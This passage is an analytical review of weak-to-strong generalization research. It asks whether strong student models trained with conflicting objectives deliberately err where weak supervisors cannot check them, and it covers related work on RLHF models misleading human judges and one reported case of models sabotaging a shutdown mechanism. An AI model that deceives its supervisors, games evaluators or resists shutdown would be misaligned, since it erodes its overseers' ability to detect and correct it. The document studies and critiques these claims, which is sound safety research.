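Yang and colleagues repeated the SimPO experiments with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The supervisors ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B. The losses again appeared in the region covered only by the strong model's knowledge, and they again made up a larger share when the capability gap was larger.

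The researchers compared the two 8-billion-parameter models to separate the effect of size from that of capability. Llama 3.1 is the more capable of the two, and the researchers take the models' scores as evidence that capability matters and size alone does not. This is plausible, but two models are limited evidence, and Llama 3.1 also differs from its predecessor in other ways, such as its training data.

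Reducing the strength of the explicit conflict from 0.5 to 0.25 lowered the deception score. The score is a share of the lost answers, so losing fewer answers under a weaker conflict wouldn't by itself lower it. The drop suggests that a stronger conflict also shifts the losses towards the blind spot. But Yang and colleagues tested only these two strengths, under SimPO, and the score is noisier when fewer answers are lost.

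### The honesty experiment

All of these experiments used harmlessness as the target. Yang and colleagues also ran a small test with honesty, which here meant declining to answer questions that have no answer. This can conflict with helpfulness, which favours always giving the user some information.

The prompts were unanswerable questions from the UnknownBench dataset, split into 400 with true labels, 400 for the supervisor to label and 400 for testing. Another 2,000 helpfulness examples provided the conflicting objective. The students were GPT-2 models trained with SimPO, and the supervisors were the two smallest GPT-2 models. Again, some of the losses were on cases covered by the strong model's knowledge but not the supervisor's.

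This is weak evidence that the effect extends beyond harmlessness. With only 400 test cases, the score could depend on a few lost answers. The helpfulness examples outnumbered the weak labels five to one, whereas the main experiments used equal numbers. The response pairs are also a problem because GPT-4 wrote every preferred response and a Llama 2 chat model wrote every rejected one, so a model could score well by learning to tell the two writing styles apart. A case may therefore count as "known" here even if the model doesn't know which questions are unanswerable.

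### Limits of the experiments

Each experiment was run only once, which matters most when comparing individual pairs of models, such as when judging whether one student's score is really higher than another's. The broad trend is more reliable because it appears across many pairs and three training methods, which would be unlikely by chance alone. Training the student without a conflict twice, with different random seeds, would help show how much of the deception score is noise. If the answers that changed between those two runs were also concentrated where only the strong model knows the answer, part of the score would be unrelated to conflicting objectives.

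The preference-optimization results have a more serious problem. Under SimPO, students of the two smallest GPT-2 supervisors were less accurate than their supervisors, so PGR was negative. Better supervisors helped, but their students still did not reliably surpass them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that weak-to-strong training needs much improvement in this setting.

This also makes the deception score harder to interpret. When the student without a conflict is poor, many of its correct answers may be only barely correct, like the 0.53 in the electricity case, so a slight disturbance could reverse them. Such pairs are therefore weak evidence of how a conflict would affect a student that had learned well from its supervisor. The reward-model experiments are better evidence on this point because most of their students did surpass their supervisors. However, those experiments use soft labels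 and probably involve fewer lost answers.

Every measurement also had the student rank two responses that someone else had written. The researchers did not check what a student would write if asked the electricity question, for example. A language model can rank a harmful response slightly higher and still be very unlikely to produce anything like it. This objection is weaker for reward models, which are used only to rank responses.

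The students were trained offline, meaning they learned from a fixed set of responses. Commercial developers often use online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses during training and can discover new kinds that earn a high reward. A fixed dataset doesn't allow this. The helpfulness labels were also true labels from an outside source. Yang and colleagues left the case where the same weak supervisor teaches both goals for later work. That case is arguably closer to people supervising a system that surpasses them, since their judgements of helpfulness would be unreliable as well.

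### Replications and extensions

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the explicit or implicit conflict experiments. The closest studies either reuse the design without the conflict or change both the training and the measure.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by some of the same researchers, belongs to the first kind. It uses the same harmlessness goal and the same three sets of 4,000 examples, with reward models from the GPT-2 family and from Pythia, a family of open models that ranged from 70 million to 1 billion parameters in these tests. The tests were meant to check theoretical results about accuracy and calibration, so the students were trained only to fit the weak labels.

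*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the blind-spot deception measure, is the most substantial extension. The researchers trained Llama-family models on two sets of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, a standard algorithm for online reinforcement learning, which Yang and colleagues had named as a next step. In each experiment, they trained the weak supervisor by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, had it choose one response from each pair, and then trained the student on those choices by either method. With supervised fine-tuning, the student imitated the supervisor's chosen responses. For reinforcement learning, the researchers first fitted a reward model to the supervisor's choices and then optimized the student against it.

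These are the students' blind-spot scores with a tolerance of 0.25:

| Dataset | How the supervisor was trained | Student trained by fine-tuning | Student trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | reinforcement learning | 0.006 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | fine-tuning | 0.023 | 0.162 |
| HH-RLHF | reinforcement learning | 0.040 | 0.073 |

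In all four comparisons, the student trained by reinforcement learning scored higher, by a factor ranging from less than 2 to about 76. In the worst case, the student made nearly half of its errors confidently, on examples where the supervisor was unsure.

This suggests that offline experiments may understate the problem, but some of the difference could come from the measure. Blind-spot deception counts only confident errors, so fine-tuned students whose confidences all lie near 0.5 will score close to zero however many mistakes they make. If reinforcement learning pushes confidences towards 0 or 1, the score will rise even if the student gets the same questions wrong.

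The students in Osooli and colleagues' experiments also had no second objective, so their errors can't be attributed to a conflict. A direct follow-up to the 2024 experiments would train one student online with a reward derived from the weak labels and a second reward that conflicts with it, and compare it with a student trained online on only the first reward.

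## Do these failures show deception?

Students with a conflicting objective lose a disproportionate share of correct answers on questions that they can answer but their weak supervisors can't. Whether this is deception depends on why the losses are concentrated there, and at least two explanations fit the published results. The student may detect which questions its supervisor can't answer and give up accuracy on those first. Or its correct answers to those questions may be the easiest to disrupt.

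Yang and colleagues define weak-to-strong deception by where the errors fall, which leaves intent open. They did not measure intent in any of their experiments, but they sometimes write as if they had found it. In their ethics statement, for example, they describe strong students as deceiving their supervisors "by intentionally producing misaligned behaviors" in areas the supervisors don't know.

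### The authors' reading: the student detects what the supervisor does not know

On this reading, the student learns from the weak supervisor's labels where they are reliable, and gives up accuracy elsewhere because the supervisor won't notice errors there.

A capable model might well be able to learn this, even from choices alone. For example, it could detect that the labels on certain topics keep contradicting what it learned in pretraining.

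A preference for errors that nobody will notice is harder to explain. The supervisor labels the data once, before the student is trained, and never sees the student's answers. The student isn't penalised for being caught, so training can't reward it for choosing errors that are harder to catch. The motive would have to come from pretraining, which seems unlikely because most of the students were small models, some of them from the GPT-2 family.

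### Another reading: weakly held answers flip first

The alternative comes from an analysis of the published data, and Yang and colleagues do not propose it themselves. They do raise a related possibility for students trained with no conflict, saying they cannot fully separate the effect of wrong labels from active deception.

In the blind spot, the weak labels are often wrong or close to 50-50. Pretraining pulls the student towards the correct response while many of the labels pull it away, so many of its answers are correct by only a small margin. Outside the blind spot, labels and pretraining mostly agree, so the student's correct answers have wider margins. Any added pressure will then overturn the narrowly correct answers, many of which are in the blind spot. This can happen even if the student has no model of its supervisor.

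The difference between the two readings can be written down. Let $z(x)$ be the log-odds that the student without a conflict gives to the correct response, so that $z = 0$ at a confidence of 0.5. Adding a conflict changes this to

$$z'(x) = z(x) + \delta + \gamma\, B(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $\delta$ is the average push from the second objective, $B(x)$ is 1 if only the strong model knows the case and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is noise. The answer is lost if $z$ is positive and $z'$ is negative. On the second reading $\gamma$ is zero: the conflict pushes equally hard everywhere, and more answers fall in the region because more of them started near zero. On the authors' reading $\gamma$ is negative, because the student gives way more readily where the supervisor is ignorant.

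The premise about labels has some outside support. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-Strong Generalization?* reports significant overfitting in strong students and attributes it to their ability to fit a weak supervisor's wrong labels. Bad labels therefore probably lower the student's confidence, but this finding doesn't show that a conflict then affects all answers equally.

The added pressure may also be unrelated to the content of the second objective. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence for claims about human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on innocuous but unusual data. Of the model's coherent responses to test questions, 5.88% were classed as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour and similar themes. These results strengthen the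 case for a comparison with a student trained on unrelated extra examples, which Yang and colleagues do not report.

Yang and colleagues also trained students on only the weak labels that were correct and confident, and the deception scores did not fall reliably. This is a problem for the simplest form of the second reading, because wrong labels can't have weakened the student's answers if there were none in the training data. But filtering also removes nearly all training examples from the blind spot, so the student may have been just as unsure there because it had so few examples to learn from.

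### The electricity case

The request for ways to steal electricity fits the second reading rather well. These are the four models' confidences in the correct response, with the log-odds added:

| Model | Confidence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (GPT-2) | 0.43 | −0.28 |
| Ceiling model (Mistral-7B, true labels) | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| Student without a conflict | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Student with an implicit conflict | 0.30 | −0.85 |

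The published table labels the ceiling model's 0.99 "Strong-Unknown". This is evidently an error, because 0.99 is far above the threshold of 0.75 and the researchers discuss the case as one the strong model knows.

The conflict moved the student's log-odds by −0.97. Here is what the same shift would do to answers held with different degrees of confidence:

| Confidence without a conflict | Confidence after a shift of −0.97 | Outcome |
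|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.30 | lost |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | lost |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | still correct |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | still correct |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | still correct |

The break-even point is about 0.72. If the student had started with 0.90 confidence in this answer, the same pressure would have lowered its confidence to about 0.77. It would still have answered correctly, and nobody would have counted the case as deception.

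Most of the damage came earlier. Between the ceiling model and the student without a conflict, the log-odds fell by about 4.5, and the conflict then took away roughly one more. Over four-fifths of the total fall therefore happened in a student whose only objective was to fit the weak labels. (The two models also trained on different examples, so the labels may not account for all of it.)

The researchers picked this single case as an illustration, so it can't show how common such barely correct answers are. It also doesn't rule out their interpretation. We don't know whether the conflict would have moved the student by 0.97 on a similar case that its supervisor understood.

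### What random losses would produce

Losses scattered at random would already give a positive deception score. If the conflict overturns each initially correct answer with the same probability, the expected score is the region's share of the initially correct answers:

$$\text{DS}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{\text{initially correct answers in the region}}{\text{all initially correct answers}}$$

Suppose a student gets 3,000 test cases right, including 450 that only the strong model knows. If a conflict randomly overturns a tenth of these 3,000 answers, the student loses 300, about 45 of them from the 450, so its deception score is about 0.15. Overturning a fifth doubles the number lost but leaves the expected score at 0.15.

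The published comparison uses the region's share of *all* test cases, which differs slightly from the chance score. If $r$ is that share and $a$ is the student's overall accuracy without a conflict, the chance score is at most $r/a$, reached when the student gets every case in the region right. For any student that does better than coin-flipping, $a$ is above 0.5, so random losses should give a score below $2r$.

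This limit applies even if we don't know the student's accuracy in each region. Of the six SimPO scores for students of GPT-2-XL, five are more than twice the region's share, so random losses can't explain them unless sampling noise is large. The exception is OPT-2.7B with an explicit conflict, which scored 0.10 when the region's share was 0.08. A student with 80% accuracy overall and no errors in the region would get that score by chance.

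### Does the growth of the score settle the question?

Yang and colleagues' observation that the score grows faster than the region is a good argument against random losses but a weak one against the second reading. Under that reading, losses depend on how firmly the student held each answer, so they should exceed the chance score wherever the region contains more than its share of weakly held answers.

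The second reading can also explain why the score rises with the student's capability. All three students in the comparison had the same supervisor, so the blind spot was the same for each. Suppose that every loss falls in that blind spot and that the losses are spread evenly across the answers there that were initially correct. A stronger student's ceiling model knows more of these cases, so some losses move from "neither model knows" to "only the strong model knows". The deception score then rises even though the conflict affects the same sorts of cases.

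Under these assumptions, the score would stay at a roughly constant multiple of the region's share. This happened with the implicit conflict, where the multiple was between 2.2 and 2.4 for all three students. The multiple should be about one divided by the blind spot's share of the initially correct answers, so GPT-2-XL would have to be unsure or wrong on about 42% to 45% of those answers. If the true figure is much higher, even losses confined to the blind spot would be too spread out to produce this multiple, and something else must be concentrating them on cases the strong model knows.

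With the explicit conflict, the multiple rose from 1.3 to 3.4, so this account isn't enough. But the explicit penalty applies only to training examples that the student is currently getting wrong. A stronger student probably gets fewer examples wrong, and bad labels may cause a larger proportion of its remaining errors. The penalty would then apply to a narrower set of cases, mostly in the blind spot. Nobody appears to have checked this, though it would take little more than recording which training examples triggered the penalty.

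Yang and colleagues also plot individual test cases and mark the answers that the conflict overturned. As the student gets stronger, these losses concentrate in the region where only the strong model is confident. However, the plots show the confidence of the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling model, while the second reading depends on the student's confidence. The electricity case would appear at 0.99, among the ceiling model's most confident answers, even though the student's confidence was only 0.53 before it lost the answer.

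### A test that could separate the two readings

To check this, researchers could take every test case that the student without a conflict gets right and group the cases by that student's confidence. Within each group, they would compare the share of cases that the student with a conflict gets wrong inside the region with the share it gets wrong outside.

The following invented results are what the second reading predicts:

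| Student's confidence without a conflict | Initially correct in the region | Lost | Initially correct elsewhere | Lost | Loss rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 200 | 80 | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 150 | 15 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 100 | 1 | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| Total | 450 | 96 | 2,550 | 168 | |

The deception score here is 96 / 264, or 0.36, compared with 0.15 by chance. Overall, the student loses 21% of its answers in the region and under 7% elsewhere, but within each row the two loss rates are identical. The overall gap exists because the student has more shaky answers in the region, so it isn't evidence of selective failure. If the authors' reading is right, the loss rate should be higher inside the region in every row, or at least in the rows with enough cases to tell.

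The test takes little extra work, because the deception score already requires all four models' confidences on every test case, and Yang and colleagues have released their code and data. A more sensitive version would estimate $\gamma$ in the earlier formula by comparing the change in log-odds instead of counting lost answers. It would use every case, including those where the conflict lowered confidence in an answer without changing it. That would help with the reward models, where there may be few lost answers to count.

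A difference between matched cases would still need careful handling, for several reasons.

- Confidence from a single training run is partly luck. A case in the region that reached 0.70 in one run might average 0.60 over many, while a case elsewhere at 0.70 might average 0.75. The first would be lost more often, and the student would look as if it were targeting the region. Averaging the student's confidence over several runs would reduce this problem.
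- The explicit conflict isn't suitable for the test. It pushes hardest where the weak labels are bad, so $\gamma$ could be negative because of the loss function alone. The implicit conflict is a fairer trial.
- The helpfulness examples might happen to resemble the cases that only the strong model knows, for instance if both involve subtle requests. Researchers could check by keeping the same strong model and swapping in a supervisor with a different blind spot. If the extra losses move with the blind spot, the explanation must involve the supervisor or its labels. If they stay put, it lies in the cases.

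The best comparison group is probably the cases that both models can answer correctly. Using it keeps the strong model's knowledge roughly constant and varies only the supervisor's, although the group may contain few low-confidence answers to match against.

If matched cases showed no difference, there would be little reason left to think that these students detect anything about their supervisors. If they did show a difference, the detection hypothesis would deserve serious attention, but as one explanation among several. Gupta and colleagues argue that claims about what a model does need a different kind of evidence from claims about the mechanism that causes it. The deception scores are evidence about behaviour, but the claim that the student perceives its supervisor's limits is about mechanism. Supporting that claim would take something like finding the student's internal estimate of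 the supervisor's reliability and showing that altering that estimate changes which answers are lost.

### A precedent: do models learn to mislead people?

Researchers have already had a similar argument over a better-known result. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at persuading these judges but no better at the tasks. The researchers called this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", and described their training procedure as standard.

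In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of the effect to missing information. They set out to build on the original code and first reproduced one of its results. On the reading task, the reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the models they trained gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

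The cause they identified was that the model being trained saw only the opening of each story. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Because the model being trained usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could teach little except persuasion.

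Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

They attribute the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy entirely to the missing information. But in a further run, they kept the new model and prompts and removed the information again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the pattern did not return, so the change of model or prompts was enough to remove it. The missing information does clearly explain why the model failed to improve.

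The re-examination also covered only one of the paper's two reading set-ups, did not retrain any models on the programming task, and did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward model were intentional, because real evaluators also work with limited time and information. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. They accept that optimizing for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only that these experiments show how much models do so in ordinary training.

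Nobody appears to have reported comparable errors in the weak-to-strong experiments, but the researchers made a similar inference. In both cases, a model failed where its judge or supervisor lacked information, and the researchers described the failure in terms of deception. A more ordinary explanation was that training may have given the model too little information to do better. Chandna and colleagues could test this explanation in their case because the original code was public, and the code for the weak-to-strong experiments is public too.

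Gupta and colleagues describe a similar case in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. The original researchers interpreted this as possible self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

### Strategic deception and errors that merely escape notice

Even if the matched comparison showed that students follow the conflicting objective more readily where their supervisors are ignorant, that would not meet most definitions of deception.

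Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. The attempt counts even if it fails, and the more consistent and planned the behaviour is, the more strategic it is. A compulsive liar who tells incoherent lies isn't strategically deceptive, and neither is a language model that flatters users because flattery was common in its training data, unless there is evidence that it does so to further some goal.

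That last example is close to the weak-to-strong case. If a student's errors fall in the blind spot because of the labels there, the pattern is an artefact of the training data, like the flattery. Researchers would need evidence that the errors serve a purpose before calling the pattern strategic.

To count as deception, the failures would also need to give somebody a false belief. The weak supervisor is a poor candidate because its role ends once it has produced its labels. The developer is a better candidate, since one who checks only what the supervisor can judge will come to believe that the student is safer than it is. The student's errors contribute to that belief, but the experiments provide no evidence that the student is trying to cause it.

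Two other definitions of deception differ in detail but also require an aim, which neither the deception score nor the blind-spot measure of Osooli and colleagues can detect. As Apollo Research explains, one used by Ward and colleagues requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. The other, from Park and colleagues, requires systematically producing false beliefs to achieve an outcome other than the truth, so an attempt isn't enough.

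Deceptive alignment is narrower still, though people sometimes confuse it with deception in general, according to the post *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*. Apollo Research defines it as an AI using strategic deception to pursue goals that its designers did not intend. The student in Yang and colleagues' results behaves a little like such a model, in that it does well where the supervisor is competent and badly where it isn't. But the researchers varied what the supervisor knew, not whether the student had reason to think anyone was watching.

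### Why the pattern matters either way

A developer who relies on a weak supervisor can't see these errors, whatever their cause. If a student gives harmful advice about obscure poisons because its training labels were wrong, the person who follows the advice is no safer than if the student had planned it. The student will also do well on the usual measures of success in both cases. Apollo Research points out that a deceptively aligned model could be safe in practice if its designers were certain to catch it misbehaving. Similarly, a student with no intent to deceive can be dangerous if nobody can catch its mistakes.

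The cause affects how harmful the errors are likely to be. Errors caused by bad labels occur wherever the labels are bad, and most of those cases may be unimportant. A student with its own aim could fail only in the few cases where failing would best serve that aim, so the same deception score could correspond to very different amounts of harm.

Whether the failures show deception also affects which remedies will help. If the trouble is noisy labels and weakly held answers, better supervisors and more training in the blind spot should reduce it, and a developer can measure the improvement on cases with known answers. This measurement is reliable only if the student behaves the same way on test cases as in use. A strategic student might not, and could learn from each new check which cases it could now fail without being caught.

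## Do the failures appear without a conflicting objective, and what predicts them?

Weak labels alone can make a student fail in the blind spot. Yang and colleagues trained some students without a conflicting objective and compared them with ceiling models trained on true labels. These students still got some cases wrong that the ceiling model knew and the supervisor did not.

### The absolute deception score

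Yang and colleagues call these failures "spontaneous" deception, and measure them with a variant of the deception score that they call the absolute deception score:

$$\text{ADS} = \frac{\left|\{x : M_{\text{no conflict}}(x) < 0.5,\; M_{\text{ceiling}}(x) \ge 0.75 > M_{\text{weak}}(x)\}\right|}{\left|\{x : M_{\text{ceiling}}(x) \ge 0.5 > M_{\text{no conflict}}(x)\}\right|}$$

The absolute score is the fraction of test cases that only the strong model knows, among those that the ceiling model gets right and the student gets wrong. It measures any damage that the weak labels have already done. The ordinary deception score leaves that damage out because it uses the student without a conflict as its reference.

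Most of the absolute scores were well above zero for both reward models and preference optimization, and they rose with the capability gap, as the ordinary scores had. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models may tend to deceive weaker ones even without a conflicting goal. But they caution that a stronger model knows more of the cases its supervisor mislabels, and those wrong labels alone could produce the rising scores. This is partly why they concentrate on the conflict experiments.

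### What copying alone would produce

The caution is justified because a student that only copied its supervisor would get a very high absolute score. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 400 of 4,000 test cases and the student copies all its judgments. All 400 cases count as unknown to the supervisor because its confidence in the correct response is below 0.5. If the ceiling model gets 300 of them right, 180 with a confidence of at least 0.75, the absolute score is 180 / 300 = 0.60.

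Suppose the strong model is replaced with a better one, whose ceiling version gets 360 of the 400 right, 306 of them confidently. The student still copies every verdict, but the score becomes 306 / 360 = 0.85. A better supervisor would probably lower the score, because the supervisor's remaining mistakes would tend to be on harder cases, where the ceiling model is less confident. Copying would therefore reproduce the trend with the capability gap.

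Real students copy only some of their supervisor's mistakes, but any copying pushes the score in the same direction. Two papers describe how students take on these mistakes, and neither account needs a second objective. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing between weak supervisors, describes a student as inheriting the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and possibly filtering out the rest. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-Strong Generalization?* describes Yang and colleagues' "deception" as strong models overfitting to noisy labels.

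The ceiling model and the student trained on different examples, so some of the losses may come from that difference rather than from the labels. Researchers could check this by training a second ceiling model on the student's examples with true labels, so that it differs from the student only in its labels.

### Eight settings with no second objective

Osooli and colleagues (April 2026) also ran experiments without a conflicting objective, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. They took 15,000 examples from each of two preference datasets and split each set equally between training the supervisor, training the student and testing. They trained each model with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which gave four pipelines, or eight settings across the two datasets. Each result is an average over three runs.

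They wanted to know what predicts blind-spot deception, the share of a student's errors that are confident while the supervisor is near 50-50. Their candidates come from a standard way of splitting up the average squared disagreement between student and supervisor:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\bar r_s - \bar r_w)^2 + \text{Var}(r_s) + \text{Var}(r_w) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_s, r_w)$$

In principle, $r_s$ and $r_w$ are the rewards the student and the supervisor assign to a response. Fine-tuned models don't produce rewards, so Osooli and colleagues instead used each model's confidence in the response the supervisor had chosen. The student variance, $\text{Var}(r_s)$, measures how much the student's confidence varies. The covariance measures how much the two models' confidences rise and fall together.

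| Dataset | Supervisor training | Student training | Student variance | Risk bound | Blind-spot deception (tolerance 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fine-tuning | fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fine-tuning | reinforcement learning | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | reinforcement learning | fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | 0.088 | 0.194 | 0.457 |
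| HH-RLHF | fine-tuning | fine-tuning | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.023 |
| HH-RLHF | fine-tuning | reinforcement learning | 0.041 | 0.174 | 0.162 |
| HH-RLHF | reinforcement learning | fine-tuning | 0.025 | 0.249 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | 0.050 | 0.170 | 0.073 |

The risk bound is an upper limit on the student's error, not a measurement of it.

Student variance was the best predictor of blind-spot deception, with a rank correlation of 0.929 across the eight settings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.833 for the risk bound and 0.595 for the covariance, which was not statistically significant. Without the most extreme setting, which had a score of 0.457, the correlation for variance was still 0.893. That check is weaker than it looks, because a rank correlation already ignores how extreme a value is, and the omitted setting ranked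 first on both measures.

Osooli and colleagues describe these results as exploratory because they have only eight settings. The settings also aren't independent, since they all start from the same two models, and on each dataset two students share each type of supervisor. The p-values (0.001 for variance) assume independence, so they probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### The risk bound

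Let $r^*$ be the true reward. The supervisor's risk is its average squared error, $\mathcal{R}_w = \mathbb{E}[(r^* - r_w)^2]$, and the student's is $\mathcal{R}_s = \mathbb{E}[(r^* - r_s)^2]$. Osooli and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{R}_s \le \left(\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_w} + \sqrt{\mathcal{M}}\right)^2$$

The proof starts by adding and subtracting $r_s$ inside the supervisor's error:

$$\mathcal{R}_w = \mathcal{R}_s + \mathcal{M} + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(r^* - r_s)(r_s - r_w)]$$

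By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expectation on the right is at least $-\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_s \mathcal{M}}$, so $\mathcal{R}_w \ge (\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_s} - \sqrt{\mathcal{M}})^2$. Taking square roots and rearranging gives $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_s} \le \sqrt{\mathcal{R}_w} + \sqrt{\mathcal{M}}$, and squaring this gives the bound.

Disagreement can't be negative, so the bound is never lower than the supervisor's own risk. It limits how much worse the student can be than its supervisor, but can't show that the student is better. The bound also rises with every disagreement, including those in which the student corrects a mistake.

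In the first row of the table, the published components give a supervisor risk of about 0.030 and a disagreement of about 0.003, which together yield the upper bound of 0.053. The same reasoning gives a lower limit, $(\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_w} - \sqrt{\mathcal{M}})^2$, of about 0.014, so the student's risk could be less than half of its supervisor's or well above it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts disagreement from the supervisor's risk and adds a correction term, so its bound can predict a gain.

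The values in the table are also a poor guide to how often either model is wrong about harm. Osooli and colleagues had no true rewards, so they set $r^*$ to the supervisor's own confidence in the response that people preferred. If the supervisor chose that response, $r^*$ and $r_w$ are identical and the example adds nothing to the supervisor's risk. If it chose the other response with a confidence near 0.5, the example adds almost nothing. A supervisor that was always wrong but never confident would therefore have a risk close to zero.

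### Is the link with variance mechanical?

The measure itself creates some correlation between variance and blind-spot deception, because it counts only confident errors, and a student whose confidences all lie near 0.5 makes few of those.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the square root of the student variance ranges from about 0.12 to 0.30. If these are standard deviations of a bell curve centred on 0.5, the cut-off of 0.25 for a confident error is more than two standard deviations from the centre for the student with the lowest variance, and less than one for the student with the highest. About 3% of the lowest-variance student's errors would then be confident, compared with 40% of the highest-variance student's.

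The same calculation works for all eight settings. The next table compares it with the broader version of Osooli and colleagues' measure, which also includes errors that the student and supervisor both make confidently.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Square root of student variance | Confident errors expected from spread alone | Broader measure, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fine-tuning → fine-tuning | 0.117 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
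| PKU-SafeRLHF | fine-tuning → reinforcement learning | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | reinforcement learning → fine-tuning | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 0.297 | 0.399 | 0.486 |
| HH-RLHF | fine-tuning → fine-tuning | 0.159 | 0.115 | 0.138 |
| HH-RLHF | fine-tuning → reinforcement learning | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.238 |
| HH-RLHF | reinforcement learning → fine-tuning | 0.158 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
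| HH-RLHF | reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 0.224 | 0.264 | 0.300 |

In seven of the eight settings, the expected value is within 0.04 of the reported one. The exception is the student with the largest variance. Its confidences seem to be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, which would give 0.50, close to the reported 0.486. Osooli and colleagues found a rank correlation of exactly 1 between student variance and this broader measure, but the calculation suggests that the correlation is mostly a result of arithmetic.

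One objection is that the researchers define student variance differently, as variation over responses sampled from the supervisor. They also report the standard deviation of each student's confidence across the 5,000 test examples, which they say is not directly comparable to that variance. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the standard deviations are 0.291, 0.116, 0.127 and 0.117, in the order of the tables above. By this measure, the first student would be the most opinionated and the last would be among the least.

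But those figures don't fit the error counts. The first student made 2,494 errors, and if its standard deviation were 0.291, its confidence in the correct response should have been below 0.2 in several hundred of them. The broader measure includes only 30 such cases. If the four standard deviations are listed in reverse order, they match the square roots of the variances to within 0.006, and the HH-RLHF figures, also reversed, match to within 0.007. The rows were probably published in reverse order. If so, the student variance is in practice almost the same as the spread of confidence across examples.

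The students also made between 2,339 and 2,802 errors on 5,000 test pairs, so their accuracy was between 44% and 53%, about the same as guessing. At that accuracy, a student's confident answers are about as likely to be wrong as right, so anything that makes it more confident also gives it more confident errors. A student that had learned the task well would have confidence near 1 on most pairs. Its variance could be low or high for reasons that have little to do with the blind spot, so the correlation might not hold for it.

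The low accuracy may partly reflect how the researchers measured confidence. They compared the average log-probability per token that a model gives to two existing responses, but they labeled the student's training data by showing the supervisor both responses and asking it to choose. A supervisor could be near 50-50 on the first test and still choose decisively on the second, so the "blind spot" here may include cases in which the supervisor was confident. In every setting, the covariance between the supervisor's confidence in the response people preferred and in the one it chose was close to zero. This would be expected if its labels matched people's preferences only about half the time, in which case they taught the student very little about harmlessness.

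Xu and colleagues give another reason not to treat wide variance as a bad sign in itself. Their analysis suggests that a student is more likely to surpass its supervisor when its predictions have lower entropy, meaning they are further from 50-50. Whether such decisive predictions help or hurt depends on whether the student is usually right, which variance doesn't measure.

### Why the worst pipeline differs between the datasets

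Variance does not fully explain the blind-spot scores. Among students trained by reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF, the one whose supervisor was also trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.457, while the one with a fine-tuned supervisor scored 0.019. On HH-RLHF the order was reversed. The student with the reinforcement-learning supervisor had the larger variance but scored 0.073, while the one with the fine-tuned supervisor scored 0.162. Both orderings held at every tolerance tested.

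Osooli and colleagues infer that the supervisor's training affects where its blind spots are, since the student's training method was the same in each comparison. On HH-RLHF, the published variances and covariances imply a correlation of about 0.89 between the confidences of student and supervisor when both were trained by reinforcement learning, and about 0.52 when the supervisor was fine-tuned. This might explain the effect, because a student that closely resembles its supervisor tends to be confidently wrong on the same examples, and blind-spot deception excludes those shared errors.

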